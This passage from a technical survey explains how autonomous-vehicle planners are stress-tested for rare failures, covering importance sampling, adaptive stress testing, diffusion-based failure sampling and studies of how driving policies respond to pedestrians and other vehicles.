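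## How are rare failures found, and how likely are they?

The policies in CARLA failed so often that three runs per width were enough to find collisions. A good planner fails far less often, so testers can run thousands of simulations without seeing a crash. They then need one kind of method to find how the planner fails and another to estimate how likely it is to fail.

### Why random simulation runs out

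In a Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws the uncertain parts of a scenario at random, such as sensor errors or the movements of other cars, and counts the failures over many runs. The draws come from a disturbance model, a probability distribution p(x) that states how likely each disturbance x is. If the true failure probability is P, the estimate from n runs has a typical relative error of

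√((1 − P) / (nP))

When failures are rare, the relative error of a failure rate estimated from random runs is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about ten million runs for a planner that fails once in 100,000.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found no collisions in 2,000 random simulations of Torc Robotics' truck planner. Each run simulated a highway cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the truck's lane, and added random errors to the position that the planner received for that vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula that researchers often use as a test subject, collided in 40.1% of its runs.

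A planner that has no collisions in 2,000 runs may still have a serious problem. If its collision probability were 0.15% per run, it would complete 2,000 independent runs without a collision about one time in twenty. The runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each, so adding more soon becomes impractical.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The estimator is

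P ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. If q makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than it really is, each failure from that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the planner fails whenever a single disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4. The probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000. By the formula above, random sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. At 47 seconds each, one after another, the runs would take nearly five years.

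Now let the tester draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4. Half of the runs fail, and the weight of a run is

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x)

A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. The average of these weights over all the runs, counting runs that did not fail as zero, is again 3.2 in 100,000. The number of runs needed depends on how much the contributions vary. The mean of the squared contributions is e^16 times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, which comes to 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting P², which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance of about 4.5 P². For a relative standard error of 10%, dividing 4.5 by 0.1² gives 450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

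The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the planner also failed when the disturbance fell below −4, the true probability of failure would double to 6.3 in 100,000. A distribution centred on 4 almost never produces such a value, so the 450 runs would still give about 3.2 in 100,000, apparently accurate to 10%. The estimator remains unbiased in theory, because q gives every failure some chance of appearing, but the chance of a run producing one of these extra failures is about 6 in 10 million billion.

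Researchers can use earlier tests to learn roughly where failures lie. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this with Gaussian-process regression for a car that must brake behind another. It estimated a failure probability of 0.00845 from 100 million random samples. With importance sampling, the estimate converged at a rate close to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for random sampling. However, the learned failure region missed some of the failures. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes that the estimate may not converge when the number of tests is strictly limited.

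### Training traffic to test a vehicle

Choosing q is harder in traffic, where x is a long sequence of moves by many cars. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q over all time steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this growth by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous car makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in. At all other moments p equals q, so the ratio is one.

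The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Crashes are so rare that most of the simulated driving contains nothing useful to learn from. They therefore removed the moments without danger and joined up the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to make the tested car crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress on the same task.

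The reward for the test traffic is derived from the variance of the estimate. A crash has a large weight if natural traffic would produce it more often than the test traffic does. These crashes make the estimate least precise, so they receive the largest penalty.

On a simulated two-lane highway, 0.32% of the 400-metre tests ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates agreed with those from 234 million tests in natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. To get an interval extending 30% either side of the estimate, the method needed 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, it needed 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million. These counts exclude training the traffic, but the same traffic sped up the testing of a second driving model about a thousandfold without retraining.

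Several of the researchers have since developed the approach into a proposal for independent safety assessment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated human driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust these probabilities until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real crash records. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in records from Michigan. The rates agree partly because the researchers calibrated the simulation to match crash statistics.

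*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source driving system Autoware. From about 3,500 runs, mostly full laps of a simulated urban test site, the researchers estimated one crash per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed failures that nobody had written a test for. In one small roundabout, the vehicle replanned its path around a car that was edging in and then stayed stuck there. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. At a green light, the vehicle stopped in the junction for a crossing car because its prediction software did not account for the other car's red light. The researchers gave the system the true positions of all objects, so the crash rate does not include the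 effect of perception errors.

Two laboratories running the same accelerated test may not get the same answer. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated a 2021 forerunner of the method 100 times on one driving model and got 100 different risk estimates. Some difference is normal for a random method that stops once its interval is narrow enough. The number of tests also varied widely between repeats, which is harder to defend. The most tests any repeat needed was nearly 90,000 for the original model but about 4,000 for another, and no one could have predicted this difference beforehand. The stopping rule also relies on the variance seen so far, so if a kind of crash with a large weight has not yet turned up, the interval looks narrow and the test can stop too early, as in the example with failures on both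 sides.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works well once a tester knows roughly where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a way of finding them. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presented it with a system that prevents aircraft from colliding, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The goal is the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A program trained by reinforcement learning, the agent, searches for it as follows:

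1. The agent reads the current state of the simulation and picks a disturbance, such as an error of half a metre in the perceived position of another vehicle.
2. The simulator adds the error, the planner reacts to it, and the simulation moves on by one time step.
3. The agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density as its reward for that step, so unlikely errors cost it more.
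4. If the run ends in a collision, there is no further penalty. If it ends without one, the agent loses a fixed amount α plus an amount proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles.
5. The agent adjusts its choices to increase its total reward and starts another run.

The reward uses logarithms because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of x standard deviations lowers the logarithm by x²/2 relative to no error. One error of 4 standard deviations lowers the sum by 8, while errors of 1 standard deviation in four successive steps lower it by 2. The agent therefore loses less reward by choosing small errors that persist than by choosing a single large one.

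The penalty α for ending a run without a collision has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for the unlikely errors that cause one. Otherwise the agent scores better by choosing ordinary errors and not colliding. In trials on the truck planner, Warner and colleagues got collisions in 72% of runs with α at 1,000 and in 96% with α at 10,000, but the error sequences at the higher setting were much less likely. The tester's choice of α can therefore make the search favour frequent collisions over likely ones.

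*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that AST also tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly, and often one that no driver could have avoided. This repetition, called mode collapse, happens because an agent that has found one high-reward way to cause a crash gets no extra reward for finding another. Corso and colleagues found a wider range of failures after they built knowledge about driving into the search. Lee also describes a version of AST that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would let a developer compare a retrained policy with its predecessor.

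### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Another remedy for mode collapse is to draw many failures in proportion to their probability instead of searching for the best one. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) does this for autonomous systems in general, using sampling to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generator that BridgeDrive uses to plan a path. Here it generates sequences of disturbances:

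1. The tester draws sequences from the disturbance model, simulates them and records a safety margin for each, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle.
2. The diffusion model learns to produce a sequence for a requested margin.
3. The tester sets a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, for example 30%, has a smaller margin.
4. The diffusion model produces new sequences for margins between this threshold and failure, and the simulator shows what margins they really lead to.
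5. The tester lowers the threshold according to the new results and retrains the model on the least safe sequences collected so far.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.

Suppose the most dangerous 30% of runs in the first round come within 8 metres of the other vehicle. The model then trains on those runs and produces sequences for distances between 8 metres and contact. If 30% of the new runs come within 3 metres, the next round starts from 3 metres. Over successive rounds, the runs can get closer to a collision even if none of the first random runs produced one.

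Delecki and colleagues checked whether the generated failures matched those that occur by chance. This required long random simulations, including two billion samples of a simulated lunar lander, which amounted to 520 days of computing on a single processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of true failures with a generated failure close by. On the lander, AST produced a failure in 91% of its runs but covered 3% of the true failures, while DiFS produced a failure in 67% of its runs and covered 88%. On a collision-avoidance system for a fighter jet, coverage was 0.2% for AST and 98% for DiFS.

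DiFS is sometimes less efficient at finding failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained DiFS models for four approaches to a road junction, and between 0.5% and 21% of their samples were failures. In most cases, the samples still closely resembled the true failures.

### The truck planner

Warner and colleagues applied both methods to Torc's planner, which chooses among long-range paths using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises the chosen path for safety and comfort. This planner is more conventional than the learned policies in CARLA, but the methods treat it as a black box, so they would work the same way on a learned policy.

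The disturbances were errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, drawn from a normal distribution that widens with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and one lane over, the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and about 22 centimetres across it. Both methods trained on 1,000 runs before the evaluation.

| | Random simulation | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
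| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Mean log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical relative speed at impact | – | 12.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

AST produced collisions about thirty times as often as DiFS, but the collisions DiFS produced were more likely. AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, so it did not succeed here. The comparison is not exact because the log-probabilities are summed only up to the moment of impact, so earlier collisions have fewer terms.

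Warner and colleagues also describe the DiFS failures as more diverse, but there were only nine collisions and no measure of variety for the truck, so Delecki and colleagues' coverage results are better evidence for this. The trained AST agent also found failures in slightly different situations. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, all 100 runs in each case ended in a collision.

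### Grouping the failures

Hundreds of collisions are of little use to an engineer if they all happen the same way. *Dynasto* (2026), another testing method, compares the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before impact, then removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining failures. Warner and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA) to compare the sensor errors that led to the collisions.

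PCA treats each run as a long list of errors, one for each time step. It finds the pattern of errors along which the runs differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. A few numbers can then describe a run, one for the amount of each pattern it contains. If a few patterns account for most of the variation, the failures have a simple common structure.

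The researchers applied PCA to 300 collisions from AST. Errors across the road followed a consistent pattern, but the first three patterns in errors along the road accounted for only 40% of their variation. The researchers sorted the patterns into three failure modes using K-means, which puts each item in the group with the nearest average. They then converted each group back into a sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario they tested.

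One eigenfailure also exposed a flaw in the search. The collision required a leftward error, but the agent first added a rightward error that served no purpose. An engineer explaining the crash from the whole sequence could mistake the rightward error for part of the cause.

Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, but their analysis does not establish this because it compares the collisions with each other and not with safe runs. An error that is the same in every collision adds no variation, so the analysis would miss it even if it were essential. The disturbance model also allows much larger errors along the road than across it. Replaying a sequence with only one kind of error would test the conclusion more directly. The three modes come only from collisions that AST found, so they may leave out failures its search did not reach.

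### Collisions that braking could not prevent

Warner and colleagues call a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required the truck to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, the most it can achieve, and a planner failure otherwise. Four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable and five were planner failures. In another ten runs, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds but the truck did not collide.

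The division is less clear than it looks from the numbers. If the vehicles are still approaching each other when they collide, the required deceleration rises without limit as the gap closes, so if measured continuously, it would pass any threshold just before impact. The result therefore depends on how often the simulation measures the gap and when it counts the other vehicle as being in the way.

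On average, the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of the four collisions by braking earlier, unless the other vehicle had only just moved into its path. In the five planner failures, the planner was using a false position, so it may not have calculated that it needed to brake to prevent the collision. Engineers could fix these failures by making the planner more cautious or by requiring more accurate perception.

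### A failure, the likeliest failure and a failure rate

The 94.6% and 3.1% in the truck study show how often each method produced a collision after being trained to do so, and are not estimates of how often the truck would collide. Such testing can give a developer three different results, and the earlier example with a normal disturbance and a limit of 4 shows how they differ.

| Result | In the example | Use |
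|---|---|---|
| A failure | A run fails at x = 4.7 | Replay it and look for the fault |
| The likeliest failure | x = 4, where the density is highest among the failures | Decide which fault to look at first |
| The failure rate | 3.2 in 100,000 | Combine it with exposure and compare the total with a safety limit |

The most likely single failure can belong to a rare type of crash. If one type of crash can happen through only a few sequences of events, and another through many sequences that are each slightly less likely, the second type can be far more common overall. A developer who fixed only the most likely failure would then leave most of the risk in place.

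Estimating a failure rate requires test runs that represent real driving, or weights that correct for the difference. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulation platform, argues that the mix of predefined scenarios does not reflect natural traffic. Liu and colleagues ran the driving system Autoware.Universe through a set of chosen tests, in which it hit 79% of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and none of those using one. This result reveals a serious weakness, but many of the tests were deliberately difficult, so 79% is not an estimate of how often the system would hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in real traffic.

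Warner and colleagues do not report a weighted failure rate for the truck, so the 2,000 random runs are the only direct evidence of how often it would collide under the assumed errors. Based on those runs, the rate is at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to only one kind of cut-in.

### What if the disturbance model is wrong?

All three results depend on an assumed disturbance model, but not equally. A sequence of errors that makes the planner crash in the simulator does so whatever probability the model gives it, so the model matters only for whether such errors could happen on the road. The most likely failure depends on how the model ranks the sequences, and the failure rate depends on the probabilities themselves, including those of very unlikely events.

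In the normal example, suppose the real errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. The most likely failure is still x = 4, but the failure rate more than quadruples, from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000.

In traffic tests, the disturbance model is a model of human driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic, including in human behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of situations. It proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated road users. Liu and colleagues' calibration corrects the frequency of crash types, but a model can match those frequencies and still misrepresent what drivers do in the seconds before a crash.

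Warner and colleagues treat their model of sensor errors as an upper bound taken from a safety requirement. They did not measure a real sensor's errors, which they consider expensive and specific to one set of hardware. They argue that if the deployed sensor meets the requirement, its errors will be no larger than those in the model, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This is a reasonable way to test a planner before its sensors are final. A planner that passes under exaggerated errors has some safety margin, although a collision found under them may never happen with a better sensor.

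The argument also assumes that smaller errors are always safer, but a driving system can pass a harder test and then fail an easier one, as InterFuser did. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports such failures among eight systems. Those tests varied the distances between vehicles rather than sensor errors, so they do not refute the argument for the truck, but they do show that the assumption needs testing. A first step would be to run the planner again with errors half as large.

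A limit on the size of errors also does not limit how long they last. The truck study adds up the log-probabilities of the time steps, which treats the errors at different steps as independent once the distance is known. Under that model, the chance that 20 successive errors all point the same way is about one in 520,000, so the 2,000 random runs would almost certainly not have included such a sequence. A slightly misaligned sensor could produce one on every trip, even if each error were well within the requirement.

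The bound also covers only the errors included in the model, which leaves out vehicles that the sensors miss and errors in speed and heading. It has to hold in every condition in which the truck drives. A sensor whose errors stay within the bound on average may exceed it in fog or low sun, and checking this requires measuring real sensors, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary.

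## Why does the model fail under a given condition?

Engineers can use a list of the conditions in which a policy drives badly to keep a vehicle off certain roads, but the list doesn't explain the failures. Suppose a policy often brakes late on wet evenings. Reflections on the road might disturb its object detection, dark clothing might make pedestrians hard to detect, or its training data might contain few evening drives. The policy will also brake late on wet roads at noon if reflections are the cause, and on dry nights if dark clothing is. An engineer who knows only that the policy brakes late on wet evenings can't predict which of these other failures will occur.

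A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. InterFuser passed the yellow-light tests because it does not reliably stop for traffic lights. To find the cause of a result, testers need to work out what would have happened if one feature of the scene had been different and the rest had stayed the same. They can check such an explanation because it predicts what the model will do in untested scenes.

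### Causal confusion

Developers train many policies by imitation, which means the network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded scenes. The network can learn the wrong reason for the driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking in the recordings from the light alone and ignore a pedestrian in front of the car. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well.

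Testing the network on more recordings would not reveal the error, because the light coincides with braking there too. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V, cited by de Haan and colleagues, two networks had the same design, but only one received the car's past path as an input. That network predicted the recorded driving better. When it drove by itself, however, it covered about half as much distance as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely between runs. A car's past motion predicts its next action well because drivers usually continue what they are doing, but it is seldom the reason for the action. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a related problem called inertia, in which a policy relies on such correlations and a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

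De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to find the true causes. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the human driver would not brake, which would show that the light does not cause braking. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes (1,024 for ten features), so they train a single network in which each feature can be switched on or off. They then find the right combination by asking an expert about the situations where the combinations disagree most, or by having the network drive with different combinations and comparing the results.

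One simpler remedy, used in the early driving network ChauffeurNet, is to randomly leave out the car's past motion during training (*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, 2025). Some newer planners still rely too heavily on the vehicle's own speed and motion (*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, 2025), and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that end-to-end planners still use biases in their training data as shortcuts. Adding a language model may introduce new shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that standard driving scores cannot show whether policies with language models do better because of causal reasoning or because of patterns in the language.

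### Removing the pedestrian from the image

Testers can also intervene on a finished policy by editing its input. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took recorded frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two versions of each, one with the pedestrian removed and one with the image darkened. They then compared the path that a policy planned from each version with its plan for the original.

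They tested six published policies. Three are from the Transfuser family (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2), and three build on vision-language models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5).

To remove a pedestrian, the researchers projected the person's annotated position into the camera image, traced the outline with one network and filled it with plausible background using another. For DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses lidar, they deleted the laser points from the person's body. The darkening lowers brightness and colour saturation and adds a blue tint and noise. A mid-grey pixel drops from 50% brightness to about 10%.

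An object detector not used for driving then checked the edits. It found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal and in 89.9% after darkening, so the pedestrian was usually undetectable after removal but still detectable in the dark. Filling in the removed area also leaves traces that might affect a policy, so the researchers pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches shifted the plans 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

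The distance between two plans X and Y is the average distance between their positions at the same moments, taken every tenth of a second for 2.5 seconds:

D(X, Y) = mean over t of ‖X_t − Y_t‖

From this come two displacements:

F = D(plan for the original, plan without the pedestrian)

I = D(plan for the original, plan for the darkened image)

F measures how far the pedestrian moves the plan, and I measures how far the darkening moves it. For example, if a policy would hold a constant speed without the pedestrian but brakes at 2 metres per second squared with the pedestrian there, F is about 2.1 metres.

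F can be large even when the plan moves closer to the pedestrian, so Yang and colleagues count a response as avoidance only if F is at least 0.5 metres and the average clearance to the pedestrian's recorded path also grows by at least 0.5 metres. Where they have a darkened version, F must also exceed I. These thresholds are low, since braking at about half a metre per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice, is enough to move the plan by 0.5 metres.

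### How rarely the plans avoided anyone

The researchers applied this test to 246 scenes from Singapore. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so a plan that did not react was usually correct. The researchers therefore also told each policy that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, to create situations that needed a reaction. Six policies, 246 scenes and three speeds gave 4,428 cases, which the researchers call cells. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in the image came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path.

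Only 15 of these 787 plans (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance when the pedestrian was in the image. Even that count is generous, because the researchers made no darkened versions at the two added speeds and could not require F to exceed I there. For every policy, the median change in clearance was 3 centimetres or less. Plans moved clearly in 121 cases, but the movement had little to do with safety, since the clearance grew in 43 and shrank in 42.

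The 787 cases are not independent, since the same scenes recur with different speeds and policies. The added speeds also give some policies contradictory inputs. AutoVLA reads four successive frames from each camera, which show the car standing still while the speed input is 8 metres per second. But the result was no better at the recorded speeds, where one of the 53 cases that needed a reaction showed genuine avoidance.

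### Five exams

Yang and colleagues built five measures from the paired plans, which they call exams, and ran them on frames from Boston and Singapore in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving:

- Planned distance is the length of the policy's plan divided by the distance the human driver covered. The study calls it "exposure", but it has nothing to do with how often a condition occurs.
- Hazard sensitivity is the safety gained from having the pedestrian in the image, in cases that need a reaction. It averages the changes in four values: whether the plan avoids contact, its smallest clearance, the time until it comes within a metre of the pedestrian, and its average clearance. It runs from −1 to 1.
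- Scaling is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the braking needed to stop in time. It is positive if a policy responds more strongly to greater danger.
- Specificity covers the cases that need no reaction. It equals e^(−D / 0.5 m), where D is the distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian, so a plan that stays put scores 1.
- The lighting ratio is the average of F divided by the average of I. It is above 1 if the pedestrian moves the plan more than the darkening does.

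For example, one plan might hit the pedestrian, coming within a metre after 1.25 seconds, while the plan for the original image stays at least a metre away throughout and has an average clearance a metre larger. The hazard sensitivity score would then be ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.76), or about 0.82. The recorded human drivers, scored against the policies' plans without the pedestrian, reached 0.57.

| Policy | Planned distance | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian in image / removed |
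|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

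The last column shows how a policy can score well for the wrong reason. DiffusionDrive's plans seldom hit the pedestrian, but this was true even when the pedestrian was missing from the image. The plans cover half the distance the human driver did, so many end before reaching anyone. If retraining made them longer, they could hit the pedestrian more often even though the policy's response to pedestrians had not worsened.

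Having the pedestrian in the image changed no policy's collision rate by more than four percentage points. Yang and colleagues also conclude that policies that plan to drive farther collide more often, but the data fit this only loosely. Alpamayo 1.5 plans farther than AutoVLA but collides about a third as often, and DiffusionDriveV2 has the fewest collisions but not the shortest plans.

Ordinary scores do not show this. Removing the pedestrian changed the policies' average distance from the human driver's path by at most 7 centimetres. On a standard benchmark score, AutoVLA ranked first of the six policies across 783 Singapore scenes, but fifth in the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

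### Darkness moved the plans more than people did

The lighting ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 across the policies, meaning that removing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as darkening the image did. In the darkened images, planned speed rose by 37% for DiffusionDrive, 16% for SimLingo and 12% for LTF, and their plans passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive 8% slower and kept more distance. It was the only policy with lidar, which the darkening did not affect, but one policy is not enough to show that lidar caused the difference.

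The comparison assumes that the correct plan is the same in the dark. A careful driver might slow down at night, so some change in the plan could be sensible, but this wouldn't justify speeding up, as three policies did. Darkening also changes every pixel, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. A low ratio therefore shows that a change of light can alter the plan more than a person in the way can, but it doesn't prove that the policy ignores people.

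### Which findings held on the other side of the road

Before analysing the nuScenes frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the researchers registered seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston, where it keeps right. They tested the predictions on 148 Singapore frames with five policies, leaving out Alpamayo 1.5 because it appeared after registration.

Four predictions held. The darkening affected every policy more than the pedestrian did. SimLingo collided most, at nearly the same rate with and without the pedestrian in the image. The policies kept nearly the same order in planned distance, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For their order in specificity, the correlation was 0.60, exactly the minimum the researchers had set. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 21 would reach at least 0.60, but the prediction also required SimLingo to come last, which made it harder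 to meet by chance.

Only 60% of the scores in Singapore stayed within their Boston intervals, though the researchers had predicted more than 70%. They had also predicted that hazard sensitivity would stay clearly below 0.15, but the Singapore intervals for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 reached 0.18 and 0.20. Their prediction about the directions in which the two edits move a plan was the opposite of what they found. A developer could therefore use such a test to compare policies before entering a new city, but should not expect the same scores there.

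The number of frames needed depends on the question. Fourteen were enough to establish that darkening has a larger effect than the pedestrian. Establishing that a policy's sensitivity to hazards differs from zero would take between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames contain a real need to react. The higher figures are extrapolated.

All these tests are open-loop, so a policy that ignored a pedestrian in one frame might have braked in the next, but the delay would still matter. By the study's formula, a car travelling at 8 metres per second needs to brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian 10 metres away. If it starts braking half a second later, it needs to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit on dry asphalt.

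The 2.5-second horizon leaves out reactions to people further away. This matters less for the 1.9%, because in those 787 cases the plan reached the pedestrian within the 2.5 seconds. SimLingo's results need more caution because it learned to drive only in the CARLA simulator, so real images were new to it. Its low scores may partly reflect this change rather than a general failure to respond to pedestrians, though it also never stopped for a blocked corridor in CARLA.

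### Detected but not avoided

The editing study shows that a pedestrian barely affects the plan, but not whether the policy fails to detect the person or detects them and doesn't react. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, distinguished between these two failures for collisions with other vehicles. They tested DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, two end-to-end planners that also output the objects they detect.

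The tests ran in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs realistic camera images from recorded drives. It puts another vehicle on a collision course, either stationary, oncoming or from the side. The researchers looked at the detections that the planner itself used. They counted the vehicle as detected if it appeared in at least half of the detections it should have appeared in, at distances of 5 to 35 metres. DiffusionDrive's runs divided as follows:

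| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive collided in 29.0% of all runs, and in 95.9% of those collisions the planner had detected the other vehicle. For SparseDrive the share was 95.8%. These shares do not depend much on the threshold. Raising it from 30% to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's share from 97.8% to 89.3% and SparseDrive's from 97.0% to 92.5%.

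The 95.9% partly reflects how seldom the planner missed anything. It also detected the other vehicle in 92% of the runs without a collision. Missing an oncoming vehicle was still dangerous, since about 79% of the few runs where this happened ended in a collision, compared with 56% of the runs where the planner detected the vehicle. Better detection would help in the runs with a miss, but it could not prevent most of the collisions.

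Detection is also only part of perception. Even when the system detects a car, the planner may work from the wrong position, as Torc's truck planner did in its collisions, or the wrong speed. This test would count a resulting collision as a planning failure, so that category includes wrong estimates of position, speed and future movement as well as bad decisions.

Seyam and colleagues tested their diagnosis by freezing each planner's perception layers and retraining only its planning layers on 50 artificial scenes designed to make that planner crash. For each scene, they calculated a path that would have avoided the collision, and they discarded scenes without one. The collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. These rates weight the three situations differently from the table. Better planning can prevent many of these collisions without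 changes to perception, although the retrained planning layers may also have learned to allow for perception errors.

The two planners had different weaknesses. Most of the crashes the search found for DiffusionDrive involved cut-ins, while those for SparseDrive involved a mix of cut-ins, oncoming vehicles and sudden braking. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes found for SparseDrive reduced its collision rate only to 30.8%. An explanation of one planner's crashes may therefore do little to explain another's, even when both react too little to vehicles they have detected. The evidence comes from two planners in one simulator, and no scene included a pedestrian or cyclist as the threat.

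### Sorting failures with a language model

A developer with hundreds of failures needs a summary of them rather than a list of runs. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that also processes images, to produce one. Experts first described the causes of 27 failures of an end-to-end planner, and GPT-4o extracted keywords from their descriptions. The researchers merged similar keywords, which left 32. A clustering algorithm then sorted these into three groups, which GPT-4o named "foreground", "background" and "weather".

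For each new failure, GPT-4o receives the camera images with the planned path drawn in. It first classifies the cause of the collision into one of the three categories, then describes it in a sentence. Asking in two steps produced descriptions closer to the experts' than asking a single question did, with a semantic distance of 3.49 instead of 4.72. The system turns the description into a request for training data, such as dim scenes with faint road markings, and a video generator produces matching scenes.

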